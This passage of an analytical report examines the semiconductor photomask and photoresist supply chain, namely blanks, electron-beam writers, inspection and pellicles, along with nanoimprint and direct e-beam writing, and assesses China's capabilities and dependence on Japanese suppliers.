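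Neither explanation accounts for the gap in KrF. For a 15% share, Chinese companies would have needed to sell about 360 million yuan of KrF photoresist in 2025. Hengkun sold 13.5 million yuan's worth in 2024, about 0.6% of that year's market, so others would have had to sell far more. The long-term contracts might eventually bring sales to that level, but the article reporting them still puts the Chinese share of KrF below 5%. A share of around 3% is more believable.

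The ArF figure holds up well. Nata's 10 million yuan was about 0.4% of the 2024 market, and the other known sellers were smaller.

These market shares could rise quickly from such a low base. Founder Securities reports that leading Chinese chipmakers are now adjusting their own processes to suit domestic resists, which takes some of the burden off suppliers. The broker was recommending resist stocks at the time, which is a reason to discount its optimism somewhat. But the national goal of making 40% of China's resist by 2026, reported by TrendForce, looks out of reach if it refers to value. Frost & Sullivan expects g-line and i-line products to make up only about 15% of the Chinese market in 2026. Even if domestic makers supplied all of these, they would still need to win almost 30% of the KrF and ArF market to meet the goal.

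## What does it take to make and inspect an advanced photomask?

A photomask starts as a blank, a glass plate 6 inches square and a quarter of an inch thick, coated with thin films but not yet patterned. A mask shop writes the corrected pattern on the blank, then etches, measures, inspects and repairs it. The shop then cleans the plate and covers it with a protective film called a pellicle. Photronics' *Form 10-K* (2025), the annual report of a large American mask maker, describes much the same sequence, with several inspections.

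The shop has to do this for every mask in a set. Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey*, with figures from ten mask makers for the year to mid-2017, gives an average of 25 masks per set for chips at 130 nm and older, and 76 for chips between 11 and 7 nm. A mask took nearly 12 days to make for 10 or 7 nm chips and 6 days for 28 nm chips. A full set costs about $5 million at 14 or 16 nm and $15 million at 7 nm, according to 金融界. At $15 million, a set of 76 costs about $200,000 per mask.

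### The blank

In a DUV mask, light passes through the glass except where a patterned film blocks it. The simplest film is chromium. Many masks for ArF scanners instead use a phase-shifting film, which lets a few percent of the light through but delays it by half a wavelength. This light cancels some of the light that spreads sideways from the openings, which sharpens the edges of the image. The blank maker has to get both the transmission and the delay right across the whole plate.

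The glass is synthetic quartz with a purity of at least 99.9999999%, and polishing must keep variations in its thickness to nanometres. Most of this expertise is in Japan. Hoya makes, polishes and coats its own glass and also runs mask shops, so it can test how a change in the glass affects the finished mask. Shin-Etsu, also a major resist maker, developed its blanks alongside the coating machines of ULVAC, another Japanese company.

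EUV masks need a different kind of blank, with a mirror on the glass and an absorbing film on top to carry the pattern. *Investigation of 3D Patterns on EUV Masks by Means of Scatterometry*, a 2011 paper, describes a mirror made of 40 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers. Each pair is about 7 nm thick, or half a wavelength. A single boundary reflects very little EUV light, but with this spacing the reflections from all the pairs reinforce each other. The absorber on that mask, including its buffer and anti-reflection layers, was 77 nm thick. Because the light arrives at a slight angle, a film this thick casts a shadow, which the correction software has to account for.

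Any particle or pit on the glass leaves a bump or dip in the mirror layers above it. A mask shop cannot dig out the defect without destroying the mirror around it. 金融界 reports that blank makers spent more than a decade cutting the number of defects on an EUV blank from hundreds to single digits, and that Hoya's latest blanks have fewer than 0.05 per square centimetre. The patterned area of a full-size mask is about 137 square centimetres, so even a blank at that limit could have about seven defects. Mask shops map them and shift the whole pattern slightly so that the absorber covers as many as possible. A blank that meets these standards can cost more than $100,000, roughly ten times as much as a DUV blank.

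Hoya and AGC, both Japanese glass companies, are the established suppliers of EUV blanks. Hoya and Shin-Etsu are the main suppliers of ArF blanks and provide almost all of those that China buys. Hoya also has more than half of the Chinese market for i-line and KrF blanks. South Korea's S&S Tech competes in the simpler types, but its phase-shifting ArF blanks are suitable only down to about the 55 nm generation.

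### Two kinds of electron-beam writer

Lasers can write the coarser masks. In 2025 Tekscend Photomask, formerly part of Japan's Toppan group, installed a laser writer from the Swedish company Mycronic at its French plant (Tekscend Photomask, 2025). Finer masks need an electron beam, but a writer that draws with a single tiny spot is far too slow. Yagawa, Ugajin and colleagues (2015) wrote in *High performance mask fabrication process for the next-generation mask production* that one full mask would take more than a few weeks. Their team at Toshiba wanted to write a mask within a day.

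A variable-shaped-beam (VSB) writer saves time by exposing a whole rectangle in one shot. Software splits every polygon in the pattern into rectangles, and the writer adjusts the beam to the size of each one, so fewer rectangles mean a shorter writing time. *L-Shape based Layout Fracturing for E-Beam Lithography*, a 2014 paper, proposes adding an aperture that would let the writer expose an L-shape in one shot instead of two, and cites earlier work that cut the number of shots by about 38% this way.

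The length of a shot depends on how much charge the resist needs and how intense the beam is. The Toshiba team used a VSB writer from the Japanese company NuFlare, with a beam of 800 amperes per square centimetre. A dose of 75 microcoulombs per square centimetre (µC/cm²) would take that beam 94 nanoseconds (ns). The beam also needs time to settle in each new position, so 200 ns per shot is a reasonable round figure:

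- 200 billion shots × 200 ns = 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours
- 1 trillion shots × 200 ns = 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours

A trillion-shot mask would occupy the mask writer for more than two days. It would also be harder to write accurately, because the beam and the temperature would have more time to drift.

A full-size mask written with 200 billion shots gets an average of one shot per square 260 nm on a side, which corresponds to 65 nm on the wafer. That is enough for a pattern of mostly straight lines. But correction software breaks up straight edges and adds small extra shapes, and the best-printing shapes it can find are often curved. A VSB writer has to approximate a curve with a staircase of rectangles. It can write one side of a straight line 1,000 nm long with a single rectangle, but a curved side with a step every 20 nm takes 50, and each small shot takes about as long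 as a large one.

Multi-beam writers avoid this problem. An electron source sends a beam through a plate with hundreds of thousands of holes, which split it into beamlets. Behind each hole, electrodes either let the beamlet through or deflect it into a stopping plate. The optics then shrink the array by a factor of 200 and sweep it across the mask, exposing it pixel by pixel. *Multi-Beam Mask Writer MBM-1000 and its Application Field* (Matsumoto, Inoue and colleagues, 2016) describes NuFlare's design, which has 512 by 512 beamlets, each 10 nm wide on the mask. The writer can give each pixel any of 1,023 levels of exposure, so it can place an edge between two pixel positions by partly exposing the edge pixels.

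The array passes over the entire mask whatever the pattern looks like. The minimum writing time is therefore:

time = dose × area / total beam current

Writing an area of 137 cm² at a dose of 75 µC/cm² with NuFlare's design current of 500 nanoamperes takes about 20,600 seconds, or 5.7 hours. Moving the stage and transferring data add to that. Multi-beam writers averaged 12.14 hours per mask in the industry survey that TMCnet (2020) reported. A year earlier, *2019 Mask makers' survey conducted by the eBeam Initiative* (Fujimura and Willis, 2019) reported an average of 8.64 hours for VSB writers, probably on simpler masks. A VSB writer is faster for a simple pattern, but a multi-beam writer is much faster for a trillion-shot mask. Matsumoto and colleagues estimated that multi-beam writing is faster above 200 billion shots per pass and a dose of 75 µC/cm².

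Mask shops use such high doses to limit random noise, as EUV fabs do. At 75 µC/cm², only about 4.7 electrons land on each square nanometre, so a pixel 10 nm on a side receives about 470, give or take 22.

Only two companies were selling multi-beam mask writers in 2024. IMS Nanofabrication, in Austria, launched its first production model in 2016, and NuFlare followed in 2022. By that year, multi-beam machines were writing practically all production EUV masks, according to the eBeam Initiative (2022), an industry group that promotes electron-beam technology. In *12th eBeam initiative survey reports semiconductor industry* (Fujimura and Willis, 2024), 95% of survey respondents agreed that EUV masks need multi-beam writers.

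DUV masks benefit too. Tekscend's chief operating officer, Mike Hadsell, said curved masks extend the life of ArF scanners and give chipmakers more advanced patterning without an investment in EUV, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *eBeam Initiative At SPIE ALP 2026* (2026). But a chipmaker can do without multi-beam writers for a DUV process. In 2017, when leading companies were preparing their 10 and 7 nm generations, 61% of experts surveyed thought VSB writers would be fast enough for the next few years. With only VSB writers, a company in SMIC's position would have longer writing times, simpler corrections, and probably a smaller margin for error on the wafer.

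### Etching and measuring the mask

After writing the pattern, the shop bakes and develops the resist, then etches the pattern into the film below. Etching a mask is easier than etching a wafer because the mask's features are four times as large. The hardest shapes to make are assist features, which are too small to print on the wafer but improve the image of their neighbours. Yagawa and colleagues etched dense lines 15.5 nm wide with a variable-shaped-beam (VSB) writer. At 14.5 nm the lines did not form because the blurred edges of neighbouring shots ran together.

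That resolution is enough for DUV masks but may not be enough for the next EUV machines. In a survey by the eBeam Initiative (2025), 40% of respondents thought High-NA EUV would need assist features of 15 nm or less. Chan-Uk Jeon, Tekscend's chief technology officer, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations* (2025) that the latest multi-beam writers and resists can already make 15 nm features, although the slow resists lengthen the writing time.

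The shop then uses electron microscopes to measure the widths of selected features, and optical tools from Zeiss of Germany and KLA of the United States to check their positions against an ideal grid. Multipatterning causes the most trouble with position.

Position errors usually change slowly across a mask. If one mask carries all the wires in a layer, neighbouring wires shift together and the gap between them hardly changes. When a fab splits the wires between two masks, each wire sits next to wires from the other mask, which the mask shop wrote separately and which has its own errors. Suppose the features on one mask are 4 nm too far left and those on the other are 4 nm too far right. After the fourfold reduction, each set is off by 1 nm on the wafer. A 20 nm gap then grows or shrinks by 2 nm, or 10%, before the scanner adds any error of its own.

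To keep the masks' contribution to 0.5 nm, the shop would have to place the features on each mask to within 1 nm across a pattern 132 mm long. Ordinary mask glass expands by about 66 nm over that length for each degree of warming. The scanner can correct uniform expansion by adjusting its magnification, but can only partly correct uneven distortion.

Multipatterning also requires more masks, one for each extra exposure or set of cuts, which is largely why sets grew to 76 masks before EUV. Each extra mask is another chance for a mistake. Data preparation errors were the leading reason customers returned masks in 2017, accounting for 28% of returns.

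### Finding defects

An inspection tool scans the finished mask and compares it with the design data, or compares two copies of the same chip on the mask. For a deep ultraviolet (DUV) mask, the tool can shine DUV light through the mask much as the scanner does, so a defect that would block or leak light in the scanner usually shows up in the inspection too.

DUV light can also find many of the defects in the absorber of an EUV mask, such as a missing piece or an unwanted bridge. It is poor at finding bumps in the mirror. Light that reflects from the top of a bump travels a shorter distance than light from the surface around it. The difference is twice the height of the bump, because the light travels in and out again. For a bump 1 nm high:

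- With EUV light at 13.5 nm, the difference is 2 / 13.5, or 15% of a wavelength.
- With DUV light at 193 nm, the difference is 2 / 193, or 1% of a wavelength.

A bump 3.4 nm high changes the path of reflected EUV light by half a wavelength, so light from the bump cancels light from its surroundings. The bump can print as a dark spot on the wafer even if the absorber pattern is perfect. The same bump looks almost flat under a DUV tool. The 2010 paper *Metrology of EUV Masks by EUV-Scatterometry and Finite Element Analysis* points out that EUV light also reflects from every layer of the mirror. The reflected light therefore carries information from below the surface that longer wavelengths largely miss.

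Actinic inspection examines a mask using the same wavelength of light that the mask will print with. The Japanese company Lasertec launched the first such tool for patterned EUV masks in 2019. In *Actinic patterned mask inspection for EUV lithography*, Todoroki and Miyai (2023) write that actinic inspection detects every type of defect that would print, while DUV inspection cannot detect these height errors, which they call phase defects. Both work for Lasertec, but the arithmetic above supports their main point.

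Mask makers produced EUV masks for years with little or no actinic inspection, which uses light at the same wavelength as the scanner. Respondents to a survey that Fujimura and Willis reported in 2024 estimated that 30% of EUV masks had undergone actinic inspection in 2023, and expected 63% in 2026. The alternative is to inspect the blank carefully, check the pattern with DUV light or electrons, then print a test wafer and look for defects that repeat in every field. A developer of domestic EUV could start this way, but only once it had a scanner that printed reliably, because otherwise it would struggle to tell whether a defect came from the mask or the exposure.

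Mask makers took time to build this experience. In the 2017 survey, they reported that only 64% of their EUV masks were good enough to use. That share rose to 74% in 2019 and 91% in 2020, close to the roughly 94% for masks of all kinds. At 64%, a shop has to start about 156 masks, each on a very expensive blank, to get 100 good ones.

EUV mask inspection is the most concentrated market in mask making for which there is a recent figure. Lasertec and KLA together had 93.3% of it in 2025, according to the market research firm Global Market Insights.

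### Repair, protection and use

If inspection finds a defect in the pattern, a repair tool focuses an electron beam on it in the presence of a gas. One gas reacts under the beam to remove unwanted material, and another deposits material where some is missing. A second machine then images the repaired area using the same wavelength as the scanner and similar angles of light, to predict how it will print. Zeiss is the main supplier of both kinds of tool. The shop cannot remove a defect buried in an EUV mask's mirror, but it may be able to trim the nearby absorber so that the pattern prints correctly.

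Finally, the shop cleans the mask and attaches the pellicle, which sits a few millimetres from the pattern. Dust that lands on the pellicle is out of focus, so it does not print. Pellicles for DUV masks are a mature product, made of a clear polymer film that absorbs very little light.

An EUV pellicle is much harder to make. It must be only tens of nanometres thick, yet survive intense heat and the scanner's movements. The light also passes through it twice, on the way to the mirror and back. A pellicle that transmits 90% of the light on each pass would leave 81%, so the scanner would lose almost a fifth of its output at the same dose.

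Some chipmakers have therefore run EUV masks without pellicles, particularly for memory, where output matters most. These masks wear out sooner than DUV masks with pellicles. In the eBeam Initiative's 2025 survey, 57% of respondents thought pellicles would extend the life of an EUV mask by up to three times. Jeon suggested that carbon nanotube films, which block little light, could be the turning point for pellicle use. Mitsui Chemicals, which plans to buy JSR, makes EUV pellicles under licence from ASML, and TSMC is converting an old fab to make its own.

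A mask needs regular checks once it is in use. Under 193 nm light, traces of chemicals can react to form a haze of tiny crystals. EUV masks can pick up particles and a film of carbon. A particle on the back of an EUV mask can also bend it, because the scanner clamps the mask flat against a holder. Lasertec (2022) offered separate tools for blank makers, mask shops and wafer fabs, including one that inspects and cleans the back of EUV masks. In October 2025, Lasertec (2025) announced a faster actinic tool designed for fabs to check their masks.

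Fabs often need more than one copy of each EUV mask because masks spend time out of use for cleaning and checks. According to the lithography expert Harry Levinson, an EUV mask costs about six times as much as an optical one. Replacing three or four DUV masks with one EUV mask therefore saves money by eliminating exposures, depositions and etches, not by making the mask set cheaper.

### Who runs the mask shops

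Large chipmakers such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel make many of their own masks in "captive" shops. Independent, or "merchant", shops sell to anyone. Tekscend is the largest, with 37.8% of the merchant market in 2024, according to figures from the industry association SEMI that the company database Envalith cites. Its competitors include Photronics and two Japanese companies, Dai Nippon Printing and Hoya.

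Captive shops, which chipmakers own, make most of the world's EUV masks. A chipmaker with its own shop can adjust the mask, the correction software and the wafer process together, and it does not have to show its newest designs to an outside supplier. SEMI put total photomask revenue at $5.56 billion in 2024, but this may understate the size of the business because captive shops do not price masks as merchant shops do.

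Both kinds of shop buy from the same few equipment makers. Photronics says that writers and inspection tools usually take at least 12 months to arrive, and that it has no long-term contracts for blanks. It also says mask demand depends mainly on the number of new chip designs rather than the number of chips sold. One mask set can print a very large number of wafers, so a country needs far fewer advanced masks than advanced wafers.

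### China's position

SMIC's own mask shop is the most advanced in China. Until 2020 it was the only one in the country that could make masks for 28 nm and below, according to 金融界, while Photronics and Toppan's mask business supplied nearly all the other advanced masks that Chinese customers bought. SMIC is now spending another 5.8 billion yuan on mask production in Shanghai.

SMIC's finished chips are the best evidence of what its mask shop can do. In June 2026 Xataka's *SMIC ya tiene lista la tecnología de fabricación de chips más avanzada* reported on SemiAnalysis's teardown of a Huawei phone processor made with SMIC's N+3 process. The process fits 113.4 million transistors into each square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6, and uses DUV quadruple patterning. Someone therefore made sets of DUV masks with the placement accuracy that quadruple patterning requires. SMIC's own shop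 is the most likely source, but a teardown cannot show who made the masks or which writer and inspection tools they used.

China's independent mask makers are much further behind. Their number has grown from four or five to more than fifteen since 2020, but the finest masks that particular companies are known to ship are for 90 nm chips:

| Company | In volume production | Next step |
|---|---|---|
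| Longtu | 90 nm | 65 nm samples with customers |
| China Resources Microelectronics' mask unit (Disi) | 90 nm, since the second half of 2024 | None reported |
| Guanshi | Line under construction in Ningbo | Range of 350 to 28 nm planned |

The head of a Chinese fab's mask division told 金融界 that the best domestic masks for 90 nm and above match those from Photronics and Toppan, and that some batches are more consistent. Photronics told investors that local rivals were multiplying in China and that competition at the low end of the market had become fierce, according to StatementDog's *Photronics Inc (PLAB) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2025). The company still has two plants in China, including a joint venture with Dai Nippon Printing in Xiamen. Chinese chipmakers are also building their own mask shops. In July 2024, DIGITIMES reported that the contract chipmaker Nexchip aimed to mass-produce masks by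 the end of that year.

金融界 puts China's self-sufficiency in masks at about 10% overall and below 3% for 28 nm and finer. The 3% figure is hard to reconcile with SMIC's output of 7 nm-class chips unless it leaves out masks that SMIC makes for itself. It probably describes the open market, where a Chinese chip designer or smaller fab would look for a supplier.

The blanks are a bigger weakness. Chinese fabs and mask shops need about 120,000 a month, and domestic companies can make only two or three thousand, or about 2%. Those numbers come from an executive at Zhongke Zhuoer, a Chinese blank maker that would benefit from more attention to the shortage, but other evidence points to a wide gap too. Chinese companies sell chromium blanks and phase-shifting blanks for KrF. An industry executive said that their best batches of the simpler types have three to five times as many defects as Japanese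 ones. For phase-shifting ArF blanks the gap is about tenfold, and Chinese companies make no EUV blanks. Quality also varies more, so two or three plates out of ten may be excellent while others miss the specification.

Glass is part of the problem, because Chinese quartz makers mostly reach a purity of 99.999%, which leaves about 10,000 times more impurities than lithography allows. Chinese companies are better at shaping and polishing the glass than at purifying it. Zhongke Zhuoer sells polished plates to Hoya and Shin-Etsu, which coat them and sell them as their own blanks.

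SMIC's advanced masks therefore almost certainly start as Japanese blanks. Stockpiling blanks would help more than stockpiling photoresist, because uncoated glass keeps far longer and the quantities are small. At 80 masks per set, 100 new designs a year would take 8,000 blanks, plus some for failures and replacement masks. That is less than a tenth of China's monthly demand for blanks of all kinds. A cut in supply would hurt designers of new chips first, while fabs could keep printing existing designs until the masks wore out.

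China has no proven domestic replacement for advanced mask writers. Hangzhou's electron-beam machine, Xizhi, writes point by point, so it would probably take weeks to write a full advanced mask. Chinese mask shops seem to rely on imported VSB or multi-beam writers for production. These machines can run for many years, so a shop that already has some is much better off than one that still has to buy them, as long as it can get spare parts.

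Inspection is at a similar stage. At a lithography conference in 2024, a Shanghai company presented equipment for actinic inspection and review of EUV masks and showed that its optics could form an image. The EUV light came from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a building. A mask shop would need a compact source that ran reliably every day and a tool fast enough to scan a whole mask in hours. China does not need this tool for SMIC's DUV masks, but it would need either the tool or a great deal of test printing before a domestic EUV scanner could make chips at a good yield.

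## Do nanoimprint and electron-beam writing avoid the mask problem?

Nanoimprint does not avoid the mask problem, because it replaces masks with templates, which are harder to write and inspect and wear out far sooner. Electron-beam writing needs no mask for the layers it writes, but it does need a fast data system, its own corrections and constant calibration. It is also so slow that its main use in chipmaking is writing masks.

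### From master template to wafer

Canon of Japan sells the most advanced imprint machine, the FPA-1200NZ2C, launched in 2023. The template is a quartz plate with a patterned area of 26 by 33 mm, the same size as the field a scanner exposes. An inkjet head places drops of resist where the pattern needs them. The press bows the template by about 10 micrometres so that its centre touches the resist first, flattens it, and waits briefly for the resist to fill the pattern. It then finely aligns the template, hardens the resist with a flash of ultraviolet light and lifts the template off. This takes about 1.3 seconds per field, according to the SemiAnalysis report *Nanoimprint Lithography* (Koch and Patel, 2025). With about 100 fields on a wafer, one press can print 25 wafers an hour, and Canon combines four presses in one machine.

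Templates wear out too quickly for anyone to write each one with an electron beam. Koch and Patel describe three generations of copies:

1. A multi-beam writer draws the pattern in resist on a quartz plate, and etching turns it into a master template. Writing a modern mask pattern takes at least eight hours.
2. A special press stamps the master's pattern into resist on fresh plates. Etching carries it into the quartz, which gives several submasters.
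3. The template maker stamps and etches working templates from the submasters in the same way. Only these touch wafers.

Every nanoimprint plate starts as the same kind of blank that mask shops use for DUV masks, with a circular hollow cut into it so that it can bend. Nanoimprint therefore still depends on blanks, which are one of China's weakest points.

Copying a master template works well. In *Metrology Requirements for Nanoimprint Lithography*, a talk for Canon's American subsidiary, Resnick (2026) compares three replicas from one master at 322 points. Their feature positions differed by only about 0.4 nm (three standard deviations). Canon's target for its replication press is four templates an hour.

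### Working at final size

A nanoimprint template carries the pattern at its final size, so a 10 nm line on the wafer is also 10 nm wide on the template, the width of a single beamlet in NuFlare's MBM-1000 mask writer. Position errors on the template are also transferred to the wafer at full size. Resnick reports masters with placement errors of roughly 1 to 1.5 nm, written on an eight-year-old multi-beam machine.

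A template pattern has a sixteenth of the area of a full-size mask pattern. (Koch and Patel give a factor of four, which is right for each side but not for the area.) At a dose of 75 µC/cm² and the MBM-1000's design current, the beam would take about 21 minutes to expose it. A template maker can therefore use a resist that needs ten times the dose, which reduces random noise, and still expose the master in under four hours.

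Even so, direct writing becomes difficult below about 20 nm. According to Koch and Patel, the memory makers Kioxia and Micron have suggested that rough edges on the master will force template makers to split finer patterns. Dai Nippon Printing (DNP), which makes templates as well as masks, has already done so. DNP (2025) announced a template with 10 nm lines in December, made by writing coarser lines with an electron beam and doubling them with self-aligned patterning. Moving multipatterning from the wafer to the template reduces the work, because the template maker does the extra steps once per master instead of once per wafer. DNP describes the template as suitable for "1.4 nm" logic, but that claim is based on the width of the lines. A logic layer also needs cuts and connections in the right places, and DNP expects to replace only some EUV exposures.

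Inspection is harder to solve because the flaws that matter are a quarter of the size they would be on an optical mask. Resnick says electron-beam inspection can resolve template defects but is too slow, while optical inspection is fast enough but lacks the resolution. His best example of repair is a 32 nm pattern from 2008, done on a machine from a company that Zeiss later bought. Repair of finer patterns is largely untested.

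### What contact does to a template

Imprinting produces random and repeating defects. A random defect, such as a cavity that the resist did not fill or a line that collapsed, spoils one spot in one field. Waiting longer before curing the resist gives it time to fill the cavities but slows imprinting. A repeating defect is on the template and appears in every field, about 100 times per wafer, until someone finds it.

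Particles are the main cause of repeating defects. In an abstract in SPIE's *Novel Patterning Technologies*, a 2025 conference programme, researchers from Kioxia and Canon report that a trapped particle damages the template through shear force, and that stiffer particles are more likely to do so. They also found that the template is better protected by a thicker residual layer, the film of hardened resist that stays on the wafer under the template's raised parts. But etching has to clear this layer before it can reach the material below, and it erodes the resist lines at the same time. Thickening the layer to protect the template therefore makes it harder to control the width of the finished lines, as does any unevenness in the layer.

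Contact also distorts the pattern, because neither the wafer nor the template is perfectly flat and pressing them together shifts features sideways. Canon's machine counters this with 16 actuators that push on the template's edges and a laser that heats selected spots to stretch them. The edge of the wafer is especially difficult because part of the rectangular field hangs over it, which makes the contact unstable. In *Nanoimprint Lithography*, an interview on the company's website, Canon's engineers describe this as a critical problem during development.

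### Canon's figures and its customers' experience

Most of the published measurements come from Canon. *Improved particle control for high volume semiconductor manufacturing for nanoimprint lithography* (Arai, Matsuoka and Azuma, 2018) reports a template life of 81 lots, or about 2,000 wafers. Another Canon paper, *Progress in nanoimprint wafer and mask systems for high volume semiconductor manufacturing*, reports a template life of up to 81 lots for a "contact test mask", presumably a test pattern of contact holes. Koch and Patel report that customers trying the machine get about 50 wafers.

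| Measure | Result | Date and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Defect density | 0.03 per cm² at worst | Resnick's 2026 talk; 32 readings over five months, using a test template with lines of 20-odd nm |
| Added particles | One per 2,500 wafers | Same talk; a target that several presses had reached |
| Overlay on a layer printed by an immersion scanner | 2.2 nm on the best wafer, 2.4 nm on average | Same talk, but the data label suggests December 2021; 96 points per field |
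| Specified overlay | 4 nm or better | Canon's product page |
| Template life | About 2,000 wafers | 2018; Canon's own test |
| Template life | About 50 wafers | 2025; unnamed customers |

Canon considers its defect density good enough for mass production of 3D NAND, a type of flash memory. Memory chips have spare cells that can replace faulty ones, but most logic circuits don't. A 1 cm² logic chip with ten imprinted layers, each with 0.03 defects per cm², would have 0.3 defects on average, and about 26% of such chips would have at least one. The actual loss would be smaller, since 0.03 was the worst reading and not every defect makes a chip fail, but the calculation covers only ten of a chip's dozens of layers.

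Canon also seems to base its template life on a customer that can tolerate some damage. At one particle per 2,500 wafers, a template would encounter 0.8 particles in 2,000 wafers. If each particle left one flaw, that would add 0.09 defects per cm² across the field. Resnick's slide gives a change in defect density of 0.1 next to a template life of 80 lots, so Canon apparently retires a template after about one new repeating defect. A memory maker might accept that, but a logic maker with ten chips in each field could lose a tenth of its output from that template and would probably replace it sooner.

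This does not explain the fortyfold gap between Canon's figure and the customers'. The most likely reason is that the customers print real device patterns on wafers that have picked up dust in other machines. Kioxia is working on ways to control this dust. Koch and Patel report the figure of 50 second-hand from unnamed customers, so it may not be typical. But Canon's engineers describe longer template life and lower costs as their next milestone, which suggests that customers are not getting 2,000 wafers in daily use.

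Overlay is closer to what memory makers need. *Nanoimprint performance improvements for high volume semiconductor device manufacturing* (Shudo, Torii and colleagues, 2024) puts the allowance for critical layers of DRAM, the main working memory in computers, at 15–20% of the half-pitch, or 2.1 to 2.8 nm at a 14 nm half-pitch. Canon's average result fits within that range, but the 4 nm on its product page does not. Koch and Patel consider the overlay about four times too large for advanced chips. They partly blame the alignment system, which reads marks only at the corners of each field, while ASML's scanners read ten times as many across the wafer.

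### How many templates a factory would need

The number of working templates follows from a simple formula:

templates per month = wafers per month × imprinted layers / template life in wafers

A fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month and imprints ten layers on each would make 300,000 wafer passes a month. According to Koch and Patel, if a template lasts 50 wafers, inspecting it takes about as long as using it up, which is two hours at 25 wafers an hour.

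| Template life | Templates per month | Time to inspect them all |
|---|---|---|
| 50 wafers | 6,000 | 12,000 hours |
| 500 wafers | 600 | 1,200 hours |
| 2,000 wafers | 150 | 300 hours |

Optical masks last well over 100,000 wafers, so the same fab would wear out no more than three a month.

Three of Canon's replication presses could make 6,000 replicas a month at their target speed. Inspecting every replica would take 17 tools running day and night, as many as the fab has presses for printing wafers. Koch and Patel expect fabs to inspect the master carefully and check only a sample of the replicas, but working out how many to sample could take months or years of trials. China would also be short of blanks, because its own suppliers can make at most 3,000 a month. If each replica lasted for 2,000 wafers, neither inspection nor the supply of blanks would be a serious problem.

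Whether nanoimprint is cheap also depends on how long its templates last. A $200,000 optical mask that prints 100,000 wafers costs $2 per wafer. To match that, a template would have to cost $100 if it lasted 50 wafers, or $4,000 if it lasted 2,000. An advanced DUV blank costs roughly $10,000 before patterning. A template can cost more when one imprint replaces several exposures, and Koch and Patel estimate that the press costs a quarter as much per wafer as an EUV scanner. But their estimate leaves out the templates. If a template lasted 50 wafers, a $10,000 blank alone would add $200 per wafer for every imprinted layer.

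### Who makes templates, and for which chips

DNP is the best-documented supplier of advanced templates. It has worked on them since 2003 and has Canon's replication press at one of its plants. Its master templates need the most precise multi-beam writers, so a country that cannot buy these machines would struggle to make its own templates.

DNP plans to start mass production of the new templates in 2027 and hopes for nanoimprint sales of 4 billion yen in its 2030 financial year. That is less than 1% of what the world spent on photomasks in 2024, so DNP does not seem to expect templates to displace masks soon.

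Among advanced chips, memory is the most plausible market for nanoimprint because it has spare cells and regular patterns. Kioxia and Micron have both tested Canon's machine, but one of their conference talks called defects "the biggest weakness for nanoimprint". Optical parts are easier to make this way. Many have few layers and repeating structures, and Canon has already used its machine to make flat lenses with nanometre-scale patterns, according to SPIE's *Nanoimprint lithography coming into its own*.

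The use of nanoimprint for advanced logic is still at the research stage. Canon and the equipment maker Tokyo Electron are developing an imprint process for dual damascene, the method that forms wires together with the vertical connections beneath them. A template with features of two depths could shape both the wires and the connections in one imprint, whereas optical lithography needs separate exposures. Canon shipped a machine to the Texas Institute for Electronics in 2024, which it says is for research and prototypes (Canon, 2024).

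A chipmaker that adopts nanoimprint also has to change the resist, underlayers, etching recipes and measurements on its existing production line. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Nanoimprint Finally Finds Its Footing*, the cost of these changes can exceed the savings from a cheaper patterning step. In the same article, Thomas Uhrmann of EV Group, which makes imprint tools for less advanced uses, expects the technology to spread through products that do not yet have an established manufacturing process.

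### What Prinano has shown

Prinano, a Hangzhou company founded in 2017, is the best-known Chinese developer of imprint machines for chips. In August 2025 it delivered its first PL-SR to a Chinese maker of specialty chips. The machine prints field by field, as Canon's does. TrendForce's *China’s Prinano Delivers First Homegrown Nanoimprint Lithography Machine, Challenging Canon* (2025) gives the PL-SR's line width as below 10 nm. EEFocus reports that the machine leaves a residual layer under 10 nm thick that varies by less than 2 nm. It also reports early trials in memory, microdisplays, silicon photonics (chips that carry light) and packaging.

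These figures describe the press and its resist. A press can print a 10 nm line only if someone has made a template with a 10 nm line on it. The figures are not evidence that China can make advanced templates, and they don't show how well the machine aligns one layer with another (overlay). Van Gerven (2025), in *China's Prinano delivers first domestic nanoimprint litho tool*, treated the machine's overlay and throughput as open questions, and Tom's Hardware only presumed that it aligns to better than 10 nm.

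Prinano has published an alignment figure for another machine, the PL-AS, which presses a whole wafer at once. TrendForce reports that its alignment can be tuned to "sub-100nm levels". In a layer with wires 20 nm wide and 20 nm apart, an error of 100 nm would put a connection two and a half wires away from its target. Many optical devices can work with much looser alignment.

Prinano has moved into optics. In June 2026 it announced that it and Shenzhen Litra Technology had produced photonic chips on 8-inch wafers without a DUV scanner, at about a tenth of the usual cost. VnEconomy's *Startup Trung Quốc sản xuất chip quang tử* notes that the company gave no figures for output, yield or defects, that no outside party had confirmed the result, and that Prinano is not trying to replace the production lines for advanced processors. The South China Morning Post also reports doubts about volume,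 yield and uses beyond photonics.

Other Chinese companies work in similar areas. HK01's *中國首台納米壓印光刻機投入產線 繞開DUV的納米壓印能走多遠？* (2026) reports that Tianren Weina of Qingdao sells imprint machines to makers of augmented-reality displays and biochips. SVG Tech (蘇大維格) makes its own moulds with laser writers that it also builds, but it uses them to pattern plastic films for optical parts and anti-counterfeiting labels, which is much less demanding than writing a quartz master for a processor.

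### Writing straight onto the wafer

An electron-beam writer has no mask, so it has to send the whole pattern to the beam again for every field. A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm², or about 700 trillion pixels 10 nm on a side. If each pixel needs 10 bits to set its exposure, one layer on one wafer takes about 900 terabytes of data. Writing one wafer an hour would require feeding the beams 2 terabits per second, and writing 100 would require 200 terabits per second. Storage is easier because all the fields are the same, so only one field has to be stored, which takes about 11 terabytes. Compression also helps, but electronics beside the beams still have to unpack the data and switch each beam at the right moment.

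The beam current is an even tighter limit. The formula for multi-beam mask writing also works for wafers:

- Charge needed at 75 µC/cm²: 75 × 707 = 53,000 microcoulombs
- Time at the MBM-1000's 500 nanoamperes: 106,000 seconds, or about 29 hours
- Time with a single beam of 1 nanoampere: 53 million seconds, or about 20 months

At that rate, it would take nearly 10,000 multi-beam writers to keep up with one immersion scanner that exposes 330 wafers an hour. Raising the current helps only up to a point, because electrons repel each other, which blurs a stronger beam more.

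A more sensitive resist also shortens the writing time, but it increases the noise. At a tenth of the dose, the same wafer takes 3 hours, and the random variation in the dose each 10 nm pixel receives rises from about 5% to 15%. A fab therefore has to choose the resist, dose and acceptable roughness together, much as it does with EUV.

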